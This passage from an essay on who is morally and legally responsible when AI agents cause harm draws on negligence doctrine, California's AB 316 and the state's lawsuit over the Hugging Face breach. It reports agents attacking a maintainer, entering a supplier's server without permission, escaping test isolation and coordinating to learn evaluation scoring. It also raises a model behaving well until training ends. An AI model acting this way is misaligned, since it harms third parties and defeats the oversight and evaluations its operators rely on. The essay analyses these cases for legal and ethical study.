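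Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. They think people make it their own while growing up, by coming to see themselves as the source of their acts and as fair targets for other people's reactions. This self-view must rest on evidence, so a model that calls its mistakes its own because its developer trained it to say so would not clearly meet the condition.

A finding about GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, comes closer. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. It considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely, or thought about what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts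 of standard tests at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts and are therefore partly responsible for their characters. A model that chose its actions by considering how they would affect its later character would be doing something similar, which neither Plum nor Beth can do. But the transcripts came from tests of a finished model, so they show the reasoning but not whether it affected what the model became. Højmark and Newman also guess that the habit grew out of attempts to work out what training would reward, which is a less admirable motive than concern for one's character.

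The worry is that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well until training ended. If one did, there would be a stronger case for attributing those goals to it than any the evidence on Mythos 5 supports, because the model would have helped to keep them.

### Which thing would be the author?

In "Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer", the name "Mythos 5" could refer to several things, including the model's weights. The weights are the same in every copy of the model and are the only part that lasts, so any stable commitments presumably depend on them. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, and the same weights stayed within the exercise in 34 of the institute's 43 runs.

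Another candidate is the single running copy that made the plan and carried it out. It is the natural choice for causal authorship, but it is an odd sort of agent because its memory of its own past is a summary that other people can rewrite, as the institute did. It may also be gone by the time anyone has questions. If the supplier in the maintenance case asks the AI agent why it entered the server, the firm will probably start a new copy and show it the logs. The new copy can interpret the decision from those records, perhaps as a person with amnesia would, since it has the same dispositions as the copy that acted.

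Sometimes no single copy of a model did the work. Claude's improvement on the Riemann hypothesis came from about 60 copies that checked one another's arguments, and many OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent, partly because it can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. A group of copies that divides up a problem and settles disagreements might therefore count as an agent, unlike copies that merely happen to do the same thing. The tools that models use are also part of the causal explanation, since no model can attack anyone without a network connection, but they contribute no values.

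The best candidate for author therefore depends on the sense of authorship. The copy or the group performed the act, while the weights hold whatever commitments the act expressed. In a human being, both belong to the same person, but in models they can be separate, which affects what people can do about a wrong. Retraining the weights would correct every future copy, including those doing unrelated work, but it may also produce a different agent. Mythos 5.1 attempted the attack in 0.3% of the institute's simulated exercises, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, and it isn't obvious whether Anthropic reformed the agent responsible or replaced it.

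Calling the maintenance agent reckless is most useful to the supplier as a claim about the weights in a particular setting, such as long tasks with network access. The supplier can test that claim by running the agent again. It can judge whether the copy that entered the server was reckless only from the records that copy left.

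## Whether a model's act ends the legal responsibility of the people behind it

A court can decide who must compensate the supplier without settling whether the AI agent was reckless. The agent is not a legal person, so the supplier would have to sue the firm, the developer or the engineer, most likely for negligence. Any of them could reply that the agent's choice to enter the server caused the loss, rather than their own carelessness. Defendants have long made similar arguments about other people's choices, and courts accept them only in some cases.

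### The five elements of negligence

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists five things that someone suing for negligence in the United States must prove:

1. The defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. The breach was a factual cause of the harm.
4. The breach was also a proximate cause of the harm.
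5. They suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, but in different ways. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and in most states (Arizona and Wisconsin are among the exceptions) this depends partly on whether harm was foreseeable. A jury then usually decides whether there was a breach, by considering how likely and how serious the foreseeable harms were and what precautions were available. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because they took the same risks. For proximate cause, the jury considers whether the harm that actually happened was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

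The supplier's claim could fail before anyone considers the AI agent's choice. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and it covers purely financial losses only in special circumstances. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering a company's database. The model destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. At present, tort law gives that company no remedy, even if the model's developer was careless. The supplier's position would be better if it had a contract with the firm that covered such losses, or if the intrusion had caused physical damage. Suppose there is no such contract but the agent's test ruined the server.

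### How far liability extends

In *Re Polemis* (1921), an English court based the extent of liability on how directly the harm followed from a careless act. Workers had let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have foreseen the spark, but the court held the company that had hired the ship liable because the fire resulted directly from the workers' carelessness.

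Later courts relied more on foreseeability. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and led to Helen Palsgraf being injured some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because she was outside the area where the guard's act created a foreseeable danger. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote. On Cardozo's approach, a judge might dismiss the supplier's claim against the developer because the developer could not have foreseen harm to a company its customer happened to buy from. The claim would have a better chance of reaching a jury on Andrews's approach.

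*The Wagon Mound* (1961) concerned whether the kind of harm must be foreseeable. A ship of that name spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The company operating the ship could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but, on the evidence, not that it would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected the directness test and held that the company was not liable for the fire. In 1966 it considered the same fire in a claim by the owners of two damaged ships. On different evidence, it found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire. He had no good reason to ignore that risk, since stopping the spill would have been easy, and the company was liable.

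The second decision is more useful for AI. A developer may know that its agents very rarely enter machines they shouldn't. If a list of permitted machines would prevent this at almost no cost, the rarity is a poor excuse for not using one.

The Third Restatement limits liability to the harms whose risk made the conduct negligent, and this rule gives similar results in most cases. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. He was negligent because she might shoot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so he isn't liable for the injury to her toe.

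### Choices that relieve an earlier wrongdoer

These cases involve accidents. When another person decides to cause the harm, the earlier wrongdoer has a better defence. The classic account is *Causation in the Law* (1959) by Hart and Tony Honoré. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) describes their thesis as the claim that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary judgements about causes.

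Hart and Honoré give the example of a man who throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a light breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it instead. A free, informed and deliberate human act normally relieves the earlier party of responsibility, because people trace the cause back to that act and no further.

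A later act doesn't end an earlier person's responsibility if whoever does it isn't free, informed or able to understand it. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a market. Two stallholders each threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. Shepherd was liable, and the chief justice reasoned that the stallholders had not acted freely because they were protecting themselves. A nurse who injects poison that a murderer has labelled as medicine acts freely but doesn't know it is poison. Small children and animals understand too little for their acts to relieve an adult who gives a child matches or sets a dog on someone.

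Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's view that people pick out abnormal events and voluntary choices as causes. If that view is right, jurors who believe that an AI agent made a free choice may be inclined to see the agent as the cause and excuse the engineer.

Abungu describes the view of Leon Green, an American legal scholar who argued in 1927 that proximate cause is a judgement about policy and fairness rather than about causes. On Green's view, a court could not work out from even a perfect theory of machine agency whether the agent's choice relieves the engineer of responsibility. It would have to decide whether relieving her was fair to the supplier.

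### Why authorship can help the defendants

Hart and Honoré's account creates a problem for the ambitious version of the separation view, which attributes the intrusion to the AI agent. The more convincing that attribution is, the more the agent resembles the stranger with the petrol, and the more easily the humans can argue that its act relieved them of responsibility. A developer could advertise its model as an independent researcher and then use that independence as a defence in court.

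The modest version is safer because causal authorship doesn't require freedom or understanding. If a child works out how to start a tractor and crashes it, the child can be the causal author of the crash, and the farmer who left the key in the tractor may still be liable.

Current models may not meet Hart and Honoré's standard. If Mythos 5 really mistook the people it attacked for characters in an exercise, its act was not fully informed. It was also carrying out a task the UK institute had given it, whereas the stranger in the forest had no connection to the man who threw the cigarette.

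Even a model that met the standard would differ from the stranger in an important way, because it cannot be sued. The forest's owner can still sue the stranger if the man with the cigarette is relieved of responsibility, but the supplier would have no one to sue if everyone behind an AI agent were relieved.

Lavy, Munden and colleagues considered intervening acts in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement compares a developer whose model a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer, who is generally not liable for a stabbing. The criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented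 the misuse.

The taskforce takes a stricter view of what an AI system does autonomously. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability depends largely on how autonomous the system was and how closely people supervised it, or should have. It is hard to justify treating developers more strictly than knife manufacturers by comparing how models and criminals make choices, since a model may deliberate more carefully than a criminal. The difference makes more sense if the knife manufacturer is relieved of responsibility partly because the criminal can answer for the stabbing. California has reached a similar result with a statute that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

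### A duty to prevent the choice

Someone who had a duty to prevent a certain choice can't use that choice as an excuse. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, although the owner had told him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The theft was free, informed and deliberate, but the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what he should have guarded against. Hart and Honoré accept this result on the grounds that the decorator did not cause the theft in the central sense but is liable for providing the opportunity.

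*Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970) is closer to the oversight of AI agents. Boys from a youth detention centre were staying on an island with three officers, who went to bed and left them unsupervised. Some of the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, since damage of this kind was very likely if nobody watched the boys. The boys' responsibility for what they did didn't excuse the officers from doing their job.

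American courts apply the same principle to employers. Ramakrishnan describes a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a charity sue an investment bank over an employee's fraud. The charity's loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud.

On this principle, the AI agent's freedom does not excuse an engineer who carelessly failed to ask which machines the test would involve, or a developer who should have tested whether its agent respected access limits. But liability here depends on fault, so if everyone took reasonable care, the supplier bears the loss.

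### When an employer pays

The law can also hold people responsible for someone else's act through vicarious liability. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver is the author of the collision and is liable for it, and the employer is liable too, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. The driver's authorship does not relieve the employer, because the employer's liability depends on the driver having done wrong. This makes vicarious liability the closest legal precedent for the separation view.

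The employee must have been acting within the scope of the job. Under a rule Ramakrishnan quotes from the Third Restatement of Agency, an act is outside that scope if it was part of an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer at all. The maintenance agent entered the server to test a repair for the firm, so a human employee who did the same would probably be within the scope. An agent that paused its repairs to defraud a stranger would probably be outside it.

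Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the UK taskforce's view that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. The AI agent is not a legal person, so on this view the firm could be vicariously liable for the engineer's careless use of the agent, but not for the agent's own conduct. The taskforce allows an exception for non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system it used harmed a patient, even if using the system was not careless. The firm probably owes its supplier no such duty.

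This obstacle comes from current law, not logic. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that Roman slaves were not legal persons, but their masters were liable for contracts the slaves made. The master was fully liable if the slave acted on orders, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave was managing one the master had provided. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI agents, or adopt O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give agents legal duties without rights, so that an agent could commit the wrong for which the firm must pay.

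### Four ways to see the intrusion

The law treats tools, animals, employees and independent adults differently, so the result depends partly on which of them the AI agent most resembles.

If the agent is a tool, its "choice" is just how the tool worked and relieves nobody of liability. The engineer is liable if she used it carelessly, and the firm is vicariously liable for her. The developer is liable if it was careless or, where courts treat software as a product, if the agent was defective. If there was no carelessness or defect, the supplier bears the loss.

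If the agent is like an animal, the supplier would sue its owner or keeper, as Mukherjee and Chang note. In American law, the keeper of straying cattle is generally liable without fault for damage they do on a neighbour's land. A dog's owner is usually liable without fault only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. An agent that enters another company's server is more like a straying cow, so the firm would have to pay. Under the rule for dogs, the firm would be liable without fault only if it had some warning, such as an earlier intrusion. It may also be unclear who the keeper is if the firm assigns the tasks but the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

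If the agent is like an employee, the firm is liable even if it was not at fault, provided that the same act by a human employee would have been a legal wrong. The developer would be like an agency that supplies temporary staff, and would usually be liable only for its own carelessness, such as supplying an agent it had not tested properly.

If the agent is like an independent adult, such as a freelance contractor, the firm is generally not liable for what it does unless the firm was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. A human contractor would have to pay for the damage, but the AI agent can't, so the supplier recovers nothing if everyone else was careful. Of the analogies, this one goes furthest in treating the agent as the author of its acts, and it gives the supplier the least protection.

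The employee comparison is the best of the four. The firm uses the agent every day for its own benefit and can change its instructions at any time, so it has much more control than a client has over a contractor. But the rule for cattle shows that lawmakers could make the firm pay without treating the agent as a wrongdoer.

### How generally to describe the harm

As long as courts rely on negligence, much will depend on how specifically they describe what happened. The developer will say that nobody could have foreseen the agent reaching this server by this route, while the supplier will say that anyone could have foreseen an agent with network access entering a machine it shouldn't. Both statements may be true, and Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depended on choosing the narrower description.

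Abungu wants courts to describe the harm broadly when deciding whether a developer owed a duty. In one example, a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for an operation, and the patient dies. In states that examine each case closely at this stage, the developer could argue that it could not have anticipated this error, and a judge might dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's proposal, it would be enough that somebody suffered a personal injury because an autonomous agent malfunctioned, was misused, or acted against its makers' intentions. The jury would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the death was a proximate result.

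Abungu argues that developers chose complex, opaque models for their performance over simpler ones that people can follow, so they shouldn't benefit in court from the unpredictability they created.

That is a good answer to a developer who claims to have been surprised, but it doesn't show what the developer should have done differently. The simpler models Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, could not have planned the hospital's schedule or found the firm's repair. In practice, the developer had to choose between an unpredictable agent and no agent. If releasing the agent was reasonable despite the risk, the developer was not negligent just because it knew something might go wrong.

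The proposal may also achieve less than it seems to. Abungu considers an objection from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who say that people can't take precautions against harms they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability still counts when the jury considers breach and proximate cause. But then a family could win the argument about description before the judge and lose much the same argument before the jury. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the supplier.

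The Third Restatement's rule suggests a better way to describe the risk, starting from the precaution that the defendant failed to take. If the developer should have tested whether its agent respected access limits, the relevant risk is that the agent would ignore them, and it doesn't matter which server it entered. A narrower description would excuse almost any developer, since no two incidents are exactly alike, while a broader one, such as "the agent might do something harmful", would cover any harm the agent caused.

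### The developer's conduct or the model's

Several legal scholars would hold developers and users vicariously liable whenever a model does something that would be negligent if a person did it. Ramakrishnan, who also worked on the proposal to give AI agents legal duties, thinks ordinary negligence is a better basis for liability because courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

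Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a database its developer had connected, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability might depend on this, because the developer may have been careless in choosing the database even if the model did nothing wrong.

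Negligence is also hard to define for a model. One suggestion is to compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to use the same model, the comparison is circular and the model can never be negligent. When a model finds a software repair that no engineer had managed to find, there may be no human performance to compare it with.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has serious gaps of its own. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer, the developer owed no duty to prevent the loss because it is purely financial. Ramakrishnan compares this with a stock trader whose escaped parrot says clever-sounding things about the market. Someone who invests on the parrot's advice and loses money can't sue the trader, and existing doctrine provides no way to distinguish the sales agent from the parrot.

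To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A court could then use the federal law against computer intrusion to define what the developer should have guarded against in the case of the model that entered the database. The same duty would let the supplier sue a careless developer even if the intrusion had damaged nothing. In cases of obvious misbehaviour, Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour, so the supplier would not first have to find out how the developer trained and tested the agent.

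This proposal removes much of the danger in calling a model the author of an act, because the more an agent's conduct resembles deliberate human wrongdoing, the more clearly the developer had a duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan does not think everyone who makes a crime possible should have such a duty. Someone who teaches a young person to code is not normally liable if the pupil later commits fraud online. A developer is much more closely connected to the wrong because it made both the agent and the agent's disposition to commit it.

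A developer who took proper care would still owe nothing. Ramakrishnan accepts this partly because stricter liability might discourage developers from releasing models that benefit many people.

Mukherjee and Chang would pay more attention to the model, but only as evidence about the people behind it. They propose that courts examine an AI system's "operational agency". How the system pursues goals would stand in for intent, how it predicts outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for a standard of care. A diagram of the causal links between the people, companies and AI systems involved would then help a court divide the blame. They call this a legal fiction because nobody has to believe that the AI is guilty.

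The safeguards are the most useful of the three. If nothing in the maintenance agent's design made it check whose server it was entering, somebody left that check out. The other two are less reliable, because a model may predict a harm that its developer never thought of, but they can still suggest what the developer might have discovered. A developer that never asks its agent direct questions, like those the UK institute asked Mythos 5, will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

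### Which of the humans is liable

None of this settles how to divide liability among the firm, the engineer and the developer. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that a broad description of foreseeable harm can establish that somebody had a duty, but argues that it can't establish who was at fault for a particular harm. Yao proposes finding the step in the agent's log that caused the harm and asking what kind of interaction was taking place.

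Yao distinguishes three kinds. A person may use AI as a simple tool and control each step. A person and an AI may collaborate, either because the AI works out how to achieve the person's aim or because the person follows the AI's advice. Or the AI may drift away from any aim that a person gave it. To classify a step, a court would ask four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
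- Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by affecting a third party or by being irreversible?

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. It was still pursuing his goal, but in a way he had not approved. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is not normally responsible for the contractor's methods. On this view, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking first.

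The maintenance agent's intrusion is the same kind of case. The firm set the goal of repairing its software, testing was an ordinary step in the repair, and the agent then affected a third party without asking anyone. The engineer would have a good defence if she never saw the list of machines and had no reason to ask for it. But the firm is both the user that set the goal and the deployer that gave the agent network access, so it is unclear how Yao's rule would divide payment between the firm and the developer.

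A more serious weakness in the comparison with contractors is that an AI agent can't be held liable. Clients usually aren't liable for a contractor's methods, but the contractor is. If this rule also protects people who delegate to an AI agent, they gain protection by specifying and supervising less. Yao limits this by treating a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority as partly at fault. It would be simpler to say that the rule applies only when there is a contractor to sue.

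Yao applies to cases of drift an old rule that an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of their own. A companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a user to harm themselves, without anyone asking it to, would be on a frolic. The user would then bear no responsibility, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective product. The frolic rule explains why the user is relieved of responsibility, but the developer's liability has to come from product law, and not every court treats software as a product.

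Yao's method also depends on good logs. The Law Gazette reports that the UK taskforce warns of possible "liability gaps" because causation is hard to prove when autonomous systems make decisions. If the record of why the agent chose the server is lost, the supplier may be unable to show that a more careful engineer would have prevented the intrusion. English law sometimes relaxes the need for such proof when several parties were careless and no single lapse was necessary or sufficient for the harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not do the same for AI, so it might be enough to show that each party's carelessness contributed materially to the damage. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. If the firm had switched the logs off, a court could assume that the missing logs would have helped the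 supplier.

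## Laws and lawsuits that make companies answer for autonomous systems

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline required passengers to apply before they flew, and it refused to pay. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

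*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is well known for the airline's apparent argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the same bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the tribunal's view that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting this. Since that is a paraphrase, the airline may have put the point less boldly. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and it made no difference whether the wrong information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

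The tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot as a tool, which was enough to decide a dispute over a wrong answer on the company's own website. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision therefore doesn't settle what a company owes when it has taken reasonable care, or what happens when an agent leaves its owner's systems and damages somebody else's.

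### California removes one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars companies from making Air Canada's argument in the state's courts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the maintenance case, the law would cover the developer, the firm and the engineer.

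The statute expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also keeps evidence about comparative fault, the share of the blame that belongs to each party. So if the supplier sued the firm for its ruined server, the firm could still argue that:

- it took reasonable care, for instance by testing whether the agent respected access limits
- the server would have failed anyway
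- no reasonable firm would have foreseen damage of this kind
- the developer had concealed a known fault, or the supplier had left its server unprotected, so one of them should bear part of the loss

A firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it may be able to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. The two arguments are hard to tell apart because the firm would use much the same evidence for both.

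The bill's history explains the overlap. The April 2025 version contained the ban but no list of exceptions. The Assembly Judiciary Committee expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then objected that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text protects those three kinds of evidence. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, reports that Senate amendments "removed opposition to the bill". With those changes, the law no longer forecloses the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably.

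The ban still prevents a defendant from treating the agent's choice as a superseding cause. However free that choice was, the firm has to argue about what people could have expected, which is difficult for a firm that bought the agent because it makes choices. A jury probably can't assign the agent a share of the blame either. If it assigned 40%, the firm would have partly succeeded with the forbidden defence, and nobody could collect that share of the damages.

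### The case for and against the bill

Supporters thought the bill stated the obvious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered AI systems tools, so that the only question in any lawsuit was which humans or companies should be responsible. The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so if its makers could blame it, injured people would have no recourse and the makers would have less reason to be careful. The institute compared the makers to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog.

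Another business group, Chamber of Progress, replied that the bill "puts the cart before the horse" because it restricted what defendants could argue while lawmakers were still working out when people should be able to sue model developers, app makers or users. TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for any harm associated with AI. Both groups expected it to discourage investment.

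The fear that the bill would impose strict liability was exaggerated, because under the final text plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called the bill "a small step" because it would not make any case easier to prove.

But in its reply to TechNet, the committee described the defence as theoretical, apparently never used in California and unlikely to succeed. If so, the law mostly saves time. In its letter, the institute argued persuasively that a clear rule would prevent years of motions and appeals over an undecided question. Courts could consider whether a company was careless without first having to decide whether a model chose freely.

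The committee also listed problems that the bill doesn't address. The owners of a rogue AI might try to avoid vicarious liability by claiming that it acted outside its duties. Fraud, defamation and some kinds of discrimination require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI causes the harm. AB 316 doesn't help a plaintiff who cannot find a human with the necessary state of mind.

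### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities when agents that should have been isolated from the internet and one another broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

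The agents got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No human chose the target or the method. Causal credit for the break-in goes to the agents, much as causal credit for the attack on the software maintainer goes to Mythos 5.

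OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, nevertheless showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

Officials had difficulty getting an explanation at first. California's law on the most advanced AI models didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding more information. California opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI.

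### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing experimental technology without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The state's two main claims are that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. In law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone has a right to, such as clean water or safe roads. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants the court to forbid such practices, restore money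 that people and organisations lost, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices.

Both claims concern what OpenAI itself did, rather than treating its agents as wrongdoers for whom it must pay. They are therefore easier to bring than a vicarious liability claim, which may require a legal person who committed the wrong. They may also cover purely financial losses, which mostly can't be recovered in negligence. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

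The state says the Hugging Face incident was only one of many. Smalley reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of them all. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint, which describes what OpenAI did hand over as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. This part of the suit is about answerability, since Bonta wants not only money but also the company's reasons and records, which a fine would not supply.

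#### Was the attack foreseeable?

The state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It says the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped.

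Elsewhere the complaint says the same models "do not behave predictably". The harm could still have been foreseeable, depending on how specifically one describes it. OpenAI could have predicted that models trained to hack, with their safeguards removed, might attack something outside a leaky test environment, even though it could not have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board and pick Hugging Face. If the precaution OpenAI should have taken was better containment, the broader description is the relevant one, and the warning signs are strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm in that sense.

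"I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said at a press conference, as Wells (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. He added that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility "for their actions". "Their" could refer to the people or to the machines. If it refers to the people, OpenAI is responsible for how it tested its models, which is all the lawsuit requires. If it refers to the machines, OpenAI would be responsible for whatever its agents did, however careful it had been. Neither AB 316 nor the complaint's argument about foreseeability extends responsibility that far.

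The complaint also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies", but it didn't need to. A court could accept that the agents planned the attack themselves and still find that OpenAI should have contained them, just as the officers in *Dorset Yacht* should have watched the boys.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Since the attack, the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said most of the incidents it had found were of low severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the BBC and the Guardian.

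The complaint about unequal treatment is a poor defence, though it may be fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar attacks by their models. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every lab knew before July that agents might escape, the escape was also more foreseeable.

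OpenAI could make the better argument that the tests were meant to measure how well a model can hack, and a model that refuses to try would reveal little. This would justify removing the safeguards inside the model but not putting a weak barrier around it, because the barrier, if anything, mattered more once the safeguards were gone.

According to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI wrote in August that its models were now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards stopped them. After that statement, the company will find it harder to call another such attack a surprise. OpenAI has since changed how it oversees its agents, which may help it show reasonable care in future but doesn't change what it did in July.

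The case is at an early stage. Bot Mutiny noted on 17 November that neither the BBC nor the Guardian had reported a ruling or a response by OpenAI in court. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated the accusations, with no new filing.

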